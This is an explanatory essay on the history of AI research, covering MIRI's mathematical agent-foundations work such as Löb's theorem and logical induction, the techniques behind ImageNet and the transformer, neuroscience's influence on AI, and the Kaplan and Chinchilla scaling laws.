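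The institute didn't necessarily expect the first AGI to come out of mathematical logic. In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed their plans with Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity evaluator, and two outside researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic). According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but that a safe AI would need a very different architecture, just as autopilot software differs from a program that only has to work most of the time.

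Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for safety research, or that safety had to come first in the design. He described a trade-off in which the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could add the results. If safety had to be included from the start, researchers could do less technical work, but they would have to persuade many more AI developers to change how they worked.

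Amodei asked about a vision system trained like a neural network. Yudkowsky was mostly happy to attach one to a Friendly AI if it ran on a well-understood learning algorithm and only formed beliefs, although he added, "I'm not sure you can do very much with it." He was far more worried about learned systems that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI's own code. He doubted that anyone could put a Friendly architecture on top of a large AI built without regard to safety.

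By choosing mathematics, MIRI was therefore betting that developers would be willing to build a different kind of AI, or that MIRI might build one itself. Muehlhauser's guess about the fastest route was good. But developers took that route, so a theory for another architecture is useful to them only if it also helps them understand the systems they have.

### Shannon's chess program

A reader complained that Soares's guide had dropped sixty years of work by people who wrote AI programs. Soares agreed that knowing what modern AI could do was nice, but didn't think it had much to do with MIRI's open problems. Like Muehlhauser, he used the example of Shannon, who in 1950 described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess. It would follow every possible game to the end and then work backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. Shannon didn't need to know which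 techniques the chess programs of the day used. It took nearly another half-century and a lot of practical knowledge for the computer Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Soares thought Friendly AI hadn't even reached Shannon's stage, because nobody could write a program that would reliably be good for humanity, even with unlimited computing power. It therefore wasn't clear what "Friendly" meant. He expected knowledge of real AI to become crucial later. "FAI as a field is just that far behind," he wrote. He was defending the choice of a group with three full-time researchers, and said he wouldn't discourage people who wanted to try something else.

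The critic answered with an idea from AI textbooks. If each step offers b choices and the goal is k steps away, a search from the start examines about b^k possibilities. Searching from both ends until the two searches meet takes only about 2b^(k/2). With ten choices and six steps, that is 2,000 possibilities instead of a million. The critic argued that theorists should likewise work towards practical designs while other people work back from those designs towards a theory, so that each group can correct the other.

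A commenter named Kaj was sympathetic to both sides but described how the theory could go wrong. Much of MIRI's work assumed an agent that maximises expected utility, which means it gives every outcome a number and picks the action with the best average. MIRI could spend years defining Friendliness for such agents and then find it had solved the wrong problem, because people building AI had discovered that expected utility maximisation was a poor way to describe decisions. Soares himself put the chance that this framework would prove inadequate at about 15%. Another commenter had a friend in graduate school who chose axioms for an idealised class of physical theories and proved that they had many useful properties. His adviser then showed him that only the trivial theory satisfied the axioms.

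Shannon is also a better example for the critics than for Soares. He calculated that a computer checking a million variations a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first perfect move. His paper describes perfect play but is mostly about practical approximations, such as scoring a position by its pieces and looking only a few moves ahead. The example also implies a worrying schedule, because if Friendly AI in 2014 was where chess was in 1950, the equivalent of Deep Blue would arrive around 2061. Soares could accept this because his average estimate for AGI was about fifty years. His critic thought dangerous AI might be only five to twenty years away, which now looks closer to right.

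As the critics expected, developers reached today's AI without first having an ideal design to approximate, and it is often unclear whether a trained network has anything like a utility function. Soares may still be right that people can't be confident a very powerful AI is safe until they can say exactly what they mean by safe. Nobody has tested that claim, because nobody has an adequate definition.

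### Why an agent can't trust its own proofs

The best-known problem in this research is about an AI that builds its successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013, and Soares explained their paper that December in *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors that share its important properties, like a floor tile that repeats.

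Suppose an AI acts only when it has a proof, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a smarter successor that will follow the same rule and use the same T. It can prove from the successor's code that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. But to approve the successor, it has to conclude that those actions *are* safe, so it needs to know that whatever T proves is true.

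Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, makes this impossible. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The theorem says that if T can prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true"), then T can already prove φ. The argument works for any T that is consistent and can do ordinary arithmetic:

1. Gödel showed how to write sentences that refer to themselves. Use his method to write a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ". In symbols, L ↔ (□L → φ).
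2. Suppose T proves L. Then it proves □L → φ, since that is what L means. It can also check its own proof of L, so it proves □L. From these two it proves φ. T can follow this reasoning too, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives a proof of □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is just L, so T has proved L. It can check that proof, which means it also proves □L.
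5. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

If T could prove, for every statement φ, that φ is true whenever T proves it, then T could also prove "0 = 1", and from that anything else, including that every action is safe. A consistent T can still prove this for a particular φ that it has already proved, but that doesn't help much here, because an AI that has to work out each of its successor's decisions in advance gains little from having a smarter successor.

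The obvious solution is for each agent to give its successor a weaker formal system, which the agent's own stronger system can prove trustworthy. But each generation would then be worse at mathematics than its parent, and the sequence of successors would eventually end.

Another attempt defined an action as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This definition guarantees that any action T proves acceptable is acceptable, which is the assumption in Löb's theorem. T can therefore prove that every action is acceptable, however dangerous.

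Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had two partial solutions. In the first, each system in an endless series trusts the next only if a certain condition holds. The condition holds in every case, but the systems can't prove that it always does. The agent never loses strength, but it ends up believing that standard set theory contains a contradiction. In the second, the agent trusts its successors as long as an unknown number k is above zero, and k falls by one with each generation. People outside the system can see that k may be as large as they like, but it isn't clear what the agent should think k is. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) showed that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if their environment is sufficiently well behaved.

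Trusting a successor too much also causes problems. For example, an agent might have to press a button at some point, with no deadline. If it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it can leave the job to the successor. If each successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove in the theory T that the other will. If T proves that they cooperate, they do, so by Löb's theorem T does prove it, and they cooperate. Andrew Critch later extended the idea to programs with limited time for finding proofs, in a paper announced in MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter*.

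This research established a limit on agents that justify their actions by formal proof. It hasn't been useful for trained systems, because a language model doesn't prove that its actions are safe, and developers judge a new model mainly by testing it. AI systems can now prove hard theorems, but they don't justify their own actions that way. Knowing the theorem would protect someone designing a proof-based agent from an error, but hardly anyone designs such agents.

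### Probabilities for mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory assumes that reasoners have worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. Soares's guide illustrates the gap this leaves with a box containing a complicated machine, which takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. If you don't know which machine is in the box, you can use probability theory to handle your uncertainty. But if you know exactly how the machine works and just haven't had time to trace the ball's path, the theory treats you as if you already know which chute the ball will drop from.

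In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published a method called logical induction to fill this gap. Their algorithm gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, as in a betting market, and treats the price as a probability. Simple computer programs act as traders, looking for patterns in the prices that they can exploit. The algorithm sets the prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. As a result, the algorithm learns patterns long before it can prove them. For example, it will eventually assign about a 10% probability to a very distant digit of π being 7, if no quick method can predict such digits any better.

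This was a considerable theoretical advance, but the algorithm is far too slow to run on anything interesting. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, wrote that "ML researchers aren't running around using logical induction", and that it wasn't meant for them. It did provide a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier. Soares called this kind of progress "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which confused him as a child, as it had confused even the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

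This aim is reasonable for basic research, but it makes success hard to judge. Soares admitted that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. Machine learning researchers who ignored the work couldn't tell whether they were missing something important, and MIRI had few ways to find out.

### From mathematicians to engineers to policy

MIRI's first formal research agenda, published in 2014, was Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Four of its six technical topics, including the two just described, concern reliable reasoning and decision-making. The other two concern how to build AI that tolerates its designers' errors and how to specify what people value.

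In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research and wanted engineers again. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) says MIRI was looking for exceptional software engineers to try out ideas in working programs. Soares explained that until then MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". The new projects included a search for an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand and direct from the beginning. Much of the code was in Haskell, one of the languages Helm had recommended because their programs are easier for computers to check. Several of the researchers came from physics. MIRI kept most of the results private, partly because they might help someone build dangerous AI.

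In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the search for a new foundation, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. He was talking about that research and not agent foundations, though people sometimes read his statement as a verdict on the latter. MIRI was still doing mathematical work in public, and two of the results it was proudest of that year were new frameworks for describing agents. One of them, Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, deals with a reasoner that hasn't thought of the true explanation. It uses learning theory, the mathematics of how well a system can learn from data, which is at least closer to what AI developers do than proofs about proofs are.

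Four years later, MIRI (2024) gave a much broader verdict, saying that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It had been scaling back its alignment research since late 2020. From 2023 it turned to public communication and governance, and it now wanted governments to agree to suspend work on the most advanced AI. It was hiring writers and governance researchers, so the subjects it hired for had changed for the third time in about ten years.

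MIRI's complaint was about the speed of the research, not the correctness of the mathematics, and it thought no better of most other alignment research. A plan that depends on finishing the theory before other people build AGI can fail even if all the theorems are true. Some people at MIRI still think the work was worth doing. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee, giving a personal opinion, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That may be a fair assessment of the work's influence on how people talk about AI risk, but it has contributed little to what engineers use to train or test models.

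### Agent foundations in 2025 and 2026

Research on trust between agents has continued, but with less emphasis on proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried to show when such agents would leave themselves unchanged.

They used *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying would only lose an ordinary decision-maker $10, so it refuses. Given the chance before the toss, it would have rewritten itself to pay. An updateless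 agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

The first proof assumes that the agent's results depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is then an equally good plan in which it behaves as the rewritten version would have. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in one enormous calculation, so it never faces the original problem of trusting a later self whose thoughts it can't predict. They also considered an agent that makes one choice at a time, but at first they had to assume that its choices would fit together well.

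A later research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes another of their assumptions, that the agent already knows what its future self will find best. Any error in that knowledge carries over to the final result without growing. The agent would therefore have to learn to predict itself better and better, and the note doesn't show that it would.

There is also a case for leaving the problem alone for now. One reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, asked whether it might be easier to study an AI whose basic learning algorithm stays fixed, even if what it learns makes it very powerful. Such an AI would be much closer to existing systems, in which people choose the training procedure and gradient descent changes the weights. The assumption of a fixed algorithm would become less realistic if AI systems took over the design of their successors. Demski and colleagues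 hope to make their theorems more realistic too, but say the theorems "have a long way to go" before they can offer much practical advice.

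## 2009 to 2017: the skills behind the deep learning breakthrough

In December 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto published the result that turned most of AI towards deep learning. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a neural network that had won a contest for naming the objects in photographs. They needed calculus to build it, but they didn't need a theory of intelligence. A month later, Helm told future Friendly AI researchers to favor discrete mathematics over calculus.

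### What went into the ImageNet result

The contest used photographs from 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses about each photograph, and it counted as an error if all five were wrong. The Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

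That network had eight layers, about 650,000 units and 60 million weights. During training, it went through 1.2 million labelled photographs roughly 90 times. This took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards with three gigabytes of memory each.

Science and engineering students learn most of the mathematics in their first two years at university. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to multiply the slopes of all the functions between a weight and the output. Many older networks used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope is never more than 1/4. Seven of these in a row can shrink the signal to (1/4)⁷, or about 1/16,000, so the early layers may hardly learn. The Toronto group used max(0, x), whose slope is 1 whenever x is positive. A smaller test network reached the same training error six times as fast with this function as with tanh, another older function.

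The group also needed linear algebra. The layers had to be *convolutional* to keep the number of weights manageable. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from a small patch of the picture, and units in different places share the same weights, since an edge looks much the same wherever it is. The network's first layer had 290,400 units and took in 150,528 numbers. Connecting every unit to every number would have required about 44 billion weights. The layer instead used 96 shared filters of 363 weights each, or about 35,000 weights in total.

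The calculations also had to run fast enough, so Krizhevsky wrote his own code to run convolutions on graphics cards, which can perform thousands of simple multiplications at once. The network was too big for one card's memory, so the group put half of it on each of two cards and had the cards exchange results only at certain layers. They had to know a lot about the hardware to do this well.

The photographs came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built by collecting pictures from the web and paying people online to label them. In an epilogue to the paper's 2017 reprint, the Toronto group called this dataset the "essential missing ingredient". Psychology did contribute, because ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a network of related meanings, which the psychologist George Miller started at Princeton in the 1980s. WordNet helped to organise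 the data for deep learning, though the program itself didn't contain it. It was a semantic network, which Yudkowsky had called poisonous to AI research.

The group found much of the rest by trying things and measuring what happened:

| What they tried | Effect on wrong first guesses |
|---|---|
| Using two cards to double the filters in each convolutional layer | 1.7 percentage points fewer |
| Making strongly active units suppress their neighbours | 1.4 points fewer |
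| Randomly shifting the colours of training pictures | More than 1 point fewer |
| Letting the regions that a layer summarises overlap | 0.4 points fewer |
| Removing one of the middle layers | About 2 points more |

They also had to stop the network from memorising its training pictures. They trained it on random crops and mirror images of the pictures, and used *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer on each round. They adjusted the size of the training steps by hand, dividing it by ten whenever the error on a separate set of pictures stopped improving.

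In a prologue to the reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers expected to design one by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. Yudkowsky had expected something similar for intelligence as a whole. The Toronto group understood their training procedure very well but didn't have to work out which visual features distinguish a leopard.

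### The transformer

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published "Attention Is All You Need". It introduced the *transformer*, the design behind almost all of today's large language models. The researchers wanted to improve machine translation. The best translation networks of the time mostly read a sentence one word at a time. Each step had to wait for the one before, which wasted much of the power of graphics cards. A transformer handles all the words of a sentence at once.

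For each word, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then combines them like this:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here QKᵀ compares every word's query with every word's key, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each word then receives a weighted average of the values. In "The cup fell off the table and it broke", the word "it" can take most of its information from "cup". Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps the scores from getting too large. Without it, if d is 64 and the numbers in the queries and keys are random with a typical size of 1, the scores have a typical size of 8. Softmax then gives nearly all the weight to one word, and the slopes become too small for the network to learn much.

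The larger version had about 213 million weights and trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100 chips. It learned to translate English into German from about 4.5 million sentence pairs. It scored 28.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and beat the previous best by more than two points.

The builders used much the same knowledge as the Toronto group, but by 2017 free software libraries could calculate the slopes automatically and run the network on graphics cards. Most researchers no longer needed to write that code by hand, which had been a rare and valuable skill in 2012.

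Attention, a method central to modern AI, came partly from introspection, which Yudkowsky had warned would show designers only the top layer of the mind. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who developed an earlier version in 2014 as an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory, has recalled thinking about how his eyes moved back and forth between two texts when he did translation exercises at school. Bengio suggested the name "attention" late in the writing of the paper, and the method doesn't seem to have come from the psychology of attention.

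### Backpropagation and the psychologists

Psychology and neuroscience deserve more credit for some of the older methods. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early trainable network called the perceptron in the late 1950s, was a psychologist. The National Academies' workshop report *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) starts its account of the brain's influence on machine learning with him.

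Rumelhart, whose 1986 paper made backpropagation famous, belonged to a research group centred on the University of California, San Diego. The group wanted to explain how people perceive, remember and use language, and thought that knowledge might be stored in the strengths of many connections instead of in rules. In one of their experiments, a network learned facts about two families of twelve people each, such as who was whose aunt. Some of its internal units came to represent a person's generation or family, although the training data labelled neither.

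However, the mathematics of backpropagation didn't depend on psychology. Krizhevsky and colleagues credit four separate sources for it, including Seppo Linnainmaa's paper on how rounding errors build up in a computer's calculations and Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis on prediction in the behavioural sciences. LeCun also published a version in French in 1985. The algorithm would have existed without the San Diego group. The psychologists' main contribution was to show that it could make a network form useful concepts of its own.

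Hinton believed that brains learn by changing the strengths of their connections, so he kept working on neural networks even when most AI researchers had lost interest. Yudkowsky's 2008 objection to comparisons with the brain was logically sound, but the hunch he criticized kept people working on a method that eventually succeeded.

### Convolution and the visual cortex

In the late 1950s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex, responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell combines signals from several simple ones.

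Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at Japan's public broadcaster, copied this arrangement in 1980 in a network called the neocognitron, which alternated layers of the two types. It learned to recognise simple patterns without backpropagation. At the end of the decade, LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits. The network that won in 2012 was a larger one of the same kind, and many of its first-layer filters learned to detect edges at particular angles, much like the cells Hubel and Wiesel studied.

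This is probably the clearest case of AI researchers borrowing an idea from neuroscience, though they changed it a good deal, because neurons in different parts of the cortex have no obvious way to share exactly the same weights. Another borrowed idea didn't last. The Toronto group made active units suppress their neighbours, based on the *lateral inhibition* that neuroscientists had observed in real neurons. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford found that this suppression didn't help their deeper networks, and mostly left it out.

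### Learning from surprise

*Temporal-difference learning*, a basic method of reinforcement learning, has roots in the study of animal conditioning. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that one signal meant a shock was coming, and then presented that signal together with a new one. The rats learned very little about the new signal, presumably because they already expected the shock. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this as an equation:

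ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

Here ΔV is the change in how strongly a signal predicts the outcome, α is a learning rate, λ is the maximum strength of prediction the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total prediction from all the signals present. When the animal already predicts the outcome, λ − ΣV is close to zero and the animal learns almost nothing.

This equation treats each trial as a single event. Richard Sutton, whose first degree was in psychology, and Andrew Barto wanted a rule that works from moment to moment, and by the 1980s they had one:

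V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the reward a learner expects from situation s onwards, r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a player thinks she has a 50% chance of winning a game, and one move later thinks she has a 70% chance. She can raise her estimate for the earlier position without waiting to see who wins.

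In the 1950s Arthur Samuel had used a similar idea in a checkers program, and part of the mathematics came from control engineering. But Sutton and Barto also took the conditioning experiments seriously, and their work later influenced research on animals in turn. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine cells in monkeys behaved much like the term in square brackets, firing more when a reward was better than the animal expected.

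### The cognitive science that the lists left out

All of this research was about how brains and animals learn or process signals, and people could turn it into equations or working programs. The reading lists of the 2000s mostly recommended other parts of cognitive science, such as evolutionary psychology and research on heuristics and biases, though Wang's courses came closer to this work.

A student could even have learned from the recommended books that neural networks were a mistake. *The Adapted Mind*, on Yudkowsky's 2007 list, has a chapter on the evolution of language by Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom. In 1988, Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince had published a long attack on a network, built by Rumelhart and his colleague James McClelland, that learned the past tenses of English verbs without explicit rules. Pinker and Prince found real faults, including some bizarre past tenses,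 and concluded that people need rules. Today's language models form past tenses without difficulty and without being given the rules.

"Learn cognitive science" was therefore good advice only for someone who happened to pick the right part of the field, and the people giving the advice mostly recommended other parts. Cognitive science also mattered less over time. Of the three Toronto researchers, only Hinton had a degree in psychology, and hardly anything in their daily work required one.

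### DeepMind's founders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. More than most people in deep learning, Hassabis and Legg had the kind of training that AGI enthusiasts of the 2000s would have recommended. Hassabis had studied computer science and designed video games before taking a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. In 2007 he and his colleagues reported that people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, also had trouble imagining new scenes. Legg had written his thesis under Hutter, on universal induction and the measurement of intelligence. Hassabis and Legg met at University College London's Gatsby Unit, which combines theoretical neuroscience with machine learning.

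Their first famous system, the deep Q-network, learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. For each situation s and action a, it estimated the future reward Q(s, a), and moved that estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, with a convolutional network producing the estimates. In the version that DeepMind published in 2015, a single design with the same settings learned 49 games separately. On 29 of them it scored at least 75% as well as a professional games tester.

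*Experience replay* was the part closest to Hassabis's own field. The system stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive frames of a game are so similar that learning from them in order works badly. Without replay, its score on the game Breakout fell from about 317 to about 10. DeepMind compared the technique to the hippocampus, which seems to replay recent experiences during rest. But Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist, had already used experience replay in 1992, two years before the best-known report of replay in sleeping rats, so he can't have got the idea from that report. Neuroscience may still have made DeepMind more interested in the technique.

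Legg's influence is easier to see in how DeepMind tested the system than in how it worked. Testing one design on 49 games was a small, practical version of the measure of intelligence he and Hutter had proposed. The agent used a neural network and didn't weigh all possible programs as AIXI would, although Joel Veness, a co-author of the paper, had earlier helped build a scaled-down AIXI that could learn a simplified Pac-Man.

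People other than the founders supplied much of the technical knowledge. The paper's lead author, Volodymyr Mnih, had studied with Hinton. Koray Kavukcuoglu had studied with LeCun, and David Silver with Sutton. The founders' backgrounds helped them decide what to aim for, but they had to hire people who could train networks.

### What language researchers cite

Citations can at least show whether AI researchers still engage with work outside their own field. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) studied natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. They took about 77,000 papers, published up to 2022, from the field's main archive and sorted the papers' 3.1 million citations into 23 fields with an automatic classifier. The classifier is right about 86% of the time.

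The share of the citations that went to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, linguistics received 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. Language researchers also cited one another more, with the share of citations going to other papers in the archive rising from one in twenty in 1980 to two in five in 2020.

Wahle and colleagues measured the overall spread of citations as 1 − Σp², where p is each field's share. This is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. They report that it fell by about 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, while the average for all 23 fields rose by 0.08. The values are hard to reconcile with the shares. If 82% of citations go to one field, the formula can't give more than 0.33, but their overall figure is 0.57, perhaps because they averaged over years. The raw shares are safer to rely on and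 show the same narrowing.

Psychology's decline is less clear than that of linguistics. Linguistics received 60% of language researchers' citations to fields outside computer science in 2000 but 27% in 2020, while the shares of mathematics and psychology rose. Wahle and colleagues attribute the rise of mathematics to deep learning and the rise of psychology to programs that deal with emotion and well-being. Language researchers still cite psychology considerably less than the average field does.

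Before 2000 the most heavily cited language papers tended to draw on more fields than the others, but in the 2010s they drew on fewer. Wahle and colleagues find this alarming, because language technology affects billions of people and its builders ought to understand them. That is a fair worry about how people use the technology, but wide reading seems to have become less necessary for making it more capable, since the field made its greatest progress while it cited a narrower range of other fields.

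Citations can also make another field look far more important than it was. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes the 49-page report in which John von Neumann set out the design of the modern computer in 1945. The report's only citation was to a founding paper of computational neuroscience, but that doesn't show that computer engineers should study the brain.

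### Does AI still need neuroscience?

Many neuroscientists, and some leading AI researchers, think neuroscience has contributed to progress in AI. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, call it an important driver of that progress and want more money for research that combines the two fields. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which artificial animals would have to handle the physical world as skilfully as real ones. The 27 signatories include Bengio and LeCun, who are well placed to judge where their own ideas came from. The paper is also an appeal for funding, so it naturally emphasizes neuroscience's successes.

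By contrast, the essay about von Neumann's report argues that many of the developments behind AI's recent success have moved away from neuroscience and that this will probably continue. Its main example is the transformer, which has no sense of time and no internal activity that unfolds over time as a brain's does.

In October 2026, The Transmitter published *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, a citation analysis by the computational neuroscientist Renato Duarte. He found that the connection between the two fields is growing, but narrow and mostly about tools. He thinks the machinery of recent AI owes "surprisingly little" to neuroscience, although the brain is still more efficient and flexible than any artificial system.

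According to two replies summarized on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page, neuroscience deserves more credit. One cites the rising absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers and the many design choices in current AI that resemble supposed features of the brain. The other recommends following the people who carried ideas between the fields instead of counting citations. One such person is David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain, Meta and Stanford. The site interviewed him the same month in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026).

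Following people is a good idea because citation counts would miss much of what Hinton took from psychology. But resemblance is weak evidence of influence, as the history of experience replay shows. The number of brain-inspired papers can also grow while their share of AI research shrinks. Duarte's view fits the record best. Neuroscience and psychology gave AI several important ideas, mostly before 1990, but someone building a language model in 2026 can do nearly all of the work without drawing on either field.

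Researchers have since also used psychology to test finished systems. In a classic false-belief test, a child watches someone put an object away and leave the room, then sees someone else move it. The child has to say where the first person will look for it, and most children get this right from about the age of four. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (2025), a review of research connecting AI and cognitive science, cites a study in which language models did about as well as six-year-olds. But many descriptions of such tests may appear in a model's training data, so a correct answer may not show the same ability that it shows in a child.

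AI researchers can easily misapply psychological theories. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,006 papers on language models from leading AI conferences and the 2,544 psychology publications they cite, and found several common mistakes of this kind (*The Incomplete Bridge*). Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) also found gaps in how AI researchers use such theories at different stages of a model's development (*A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs*). A psychologist's training in designing experiments and ruling out other explanations could help here, even if it isn't much use for building the models.

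## 2017 to 2026: scaling, and what physics and probability contributed

Once researchers had the transformer, they could greatly improve language models just by training larger ones on more text. But training a large model cost so much that a company could usually afford only one attempt, so it had to predict the result. Several of the people who worked out how to make these predictions were physicists.

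### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. For language models, the error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of one) that came next. Researchers call this the log loss and usually calculate it with natural logarithms, which gives a result in units called nats.

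Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only the number of weights N or the number of tokens D held a model back, its loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

Doubling the number of weights therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The network's shape hardly mattered; a network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

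Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget C, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73. By their estimate, someone with ten times the budget should make the model more than five times as large but use slightly less than twice as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models followed this advice.

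Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each weight. They fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can be certain what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. To test the paper's conclusion, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times as much text.

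Here is the calculation for both models, with the constants that other researchers later corrected (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658):

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from too few weights | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from too little data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
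| Total | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

The typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rises only from 13.5% to 13.9%, but Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It also scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and needed much less compute to run.

The method is limited because the formula predicts a model's loss but not what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth progress in the loss could hide sudden changes in ability.

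### What later work corrected

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) explained the two groups' disagreement two years later. Using more than 900 training runs, the team traced it to three causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested a different one, that Kaplan's group lowered the step size too slowly during training. Copying the 2020 method gave an exponent of about 0.85. Counting the arithmetic in the network's last layer, which Kaplan's group had left out, reduced it to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the period at the start when the step size gradually rises, reduced it to 0.60. Choosing the optimiser's settings separately for each model size brought it to about 0.50, as in the Chinchilla paper.

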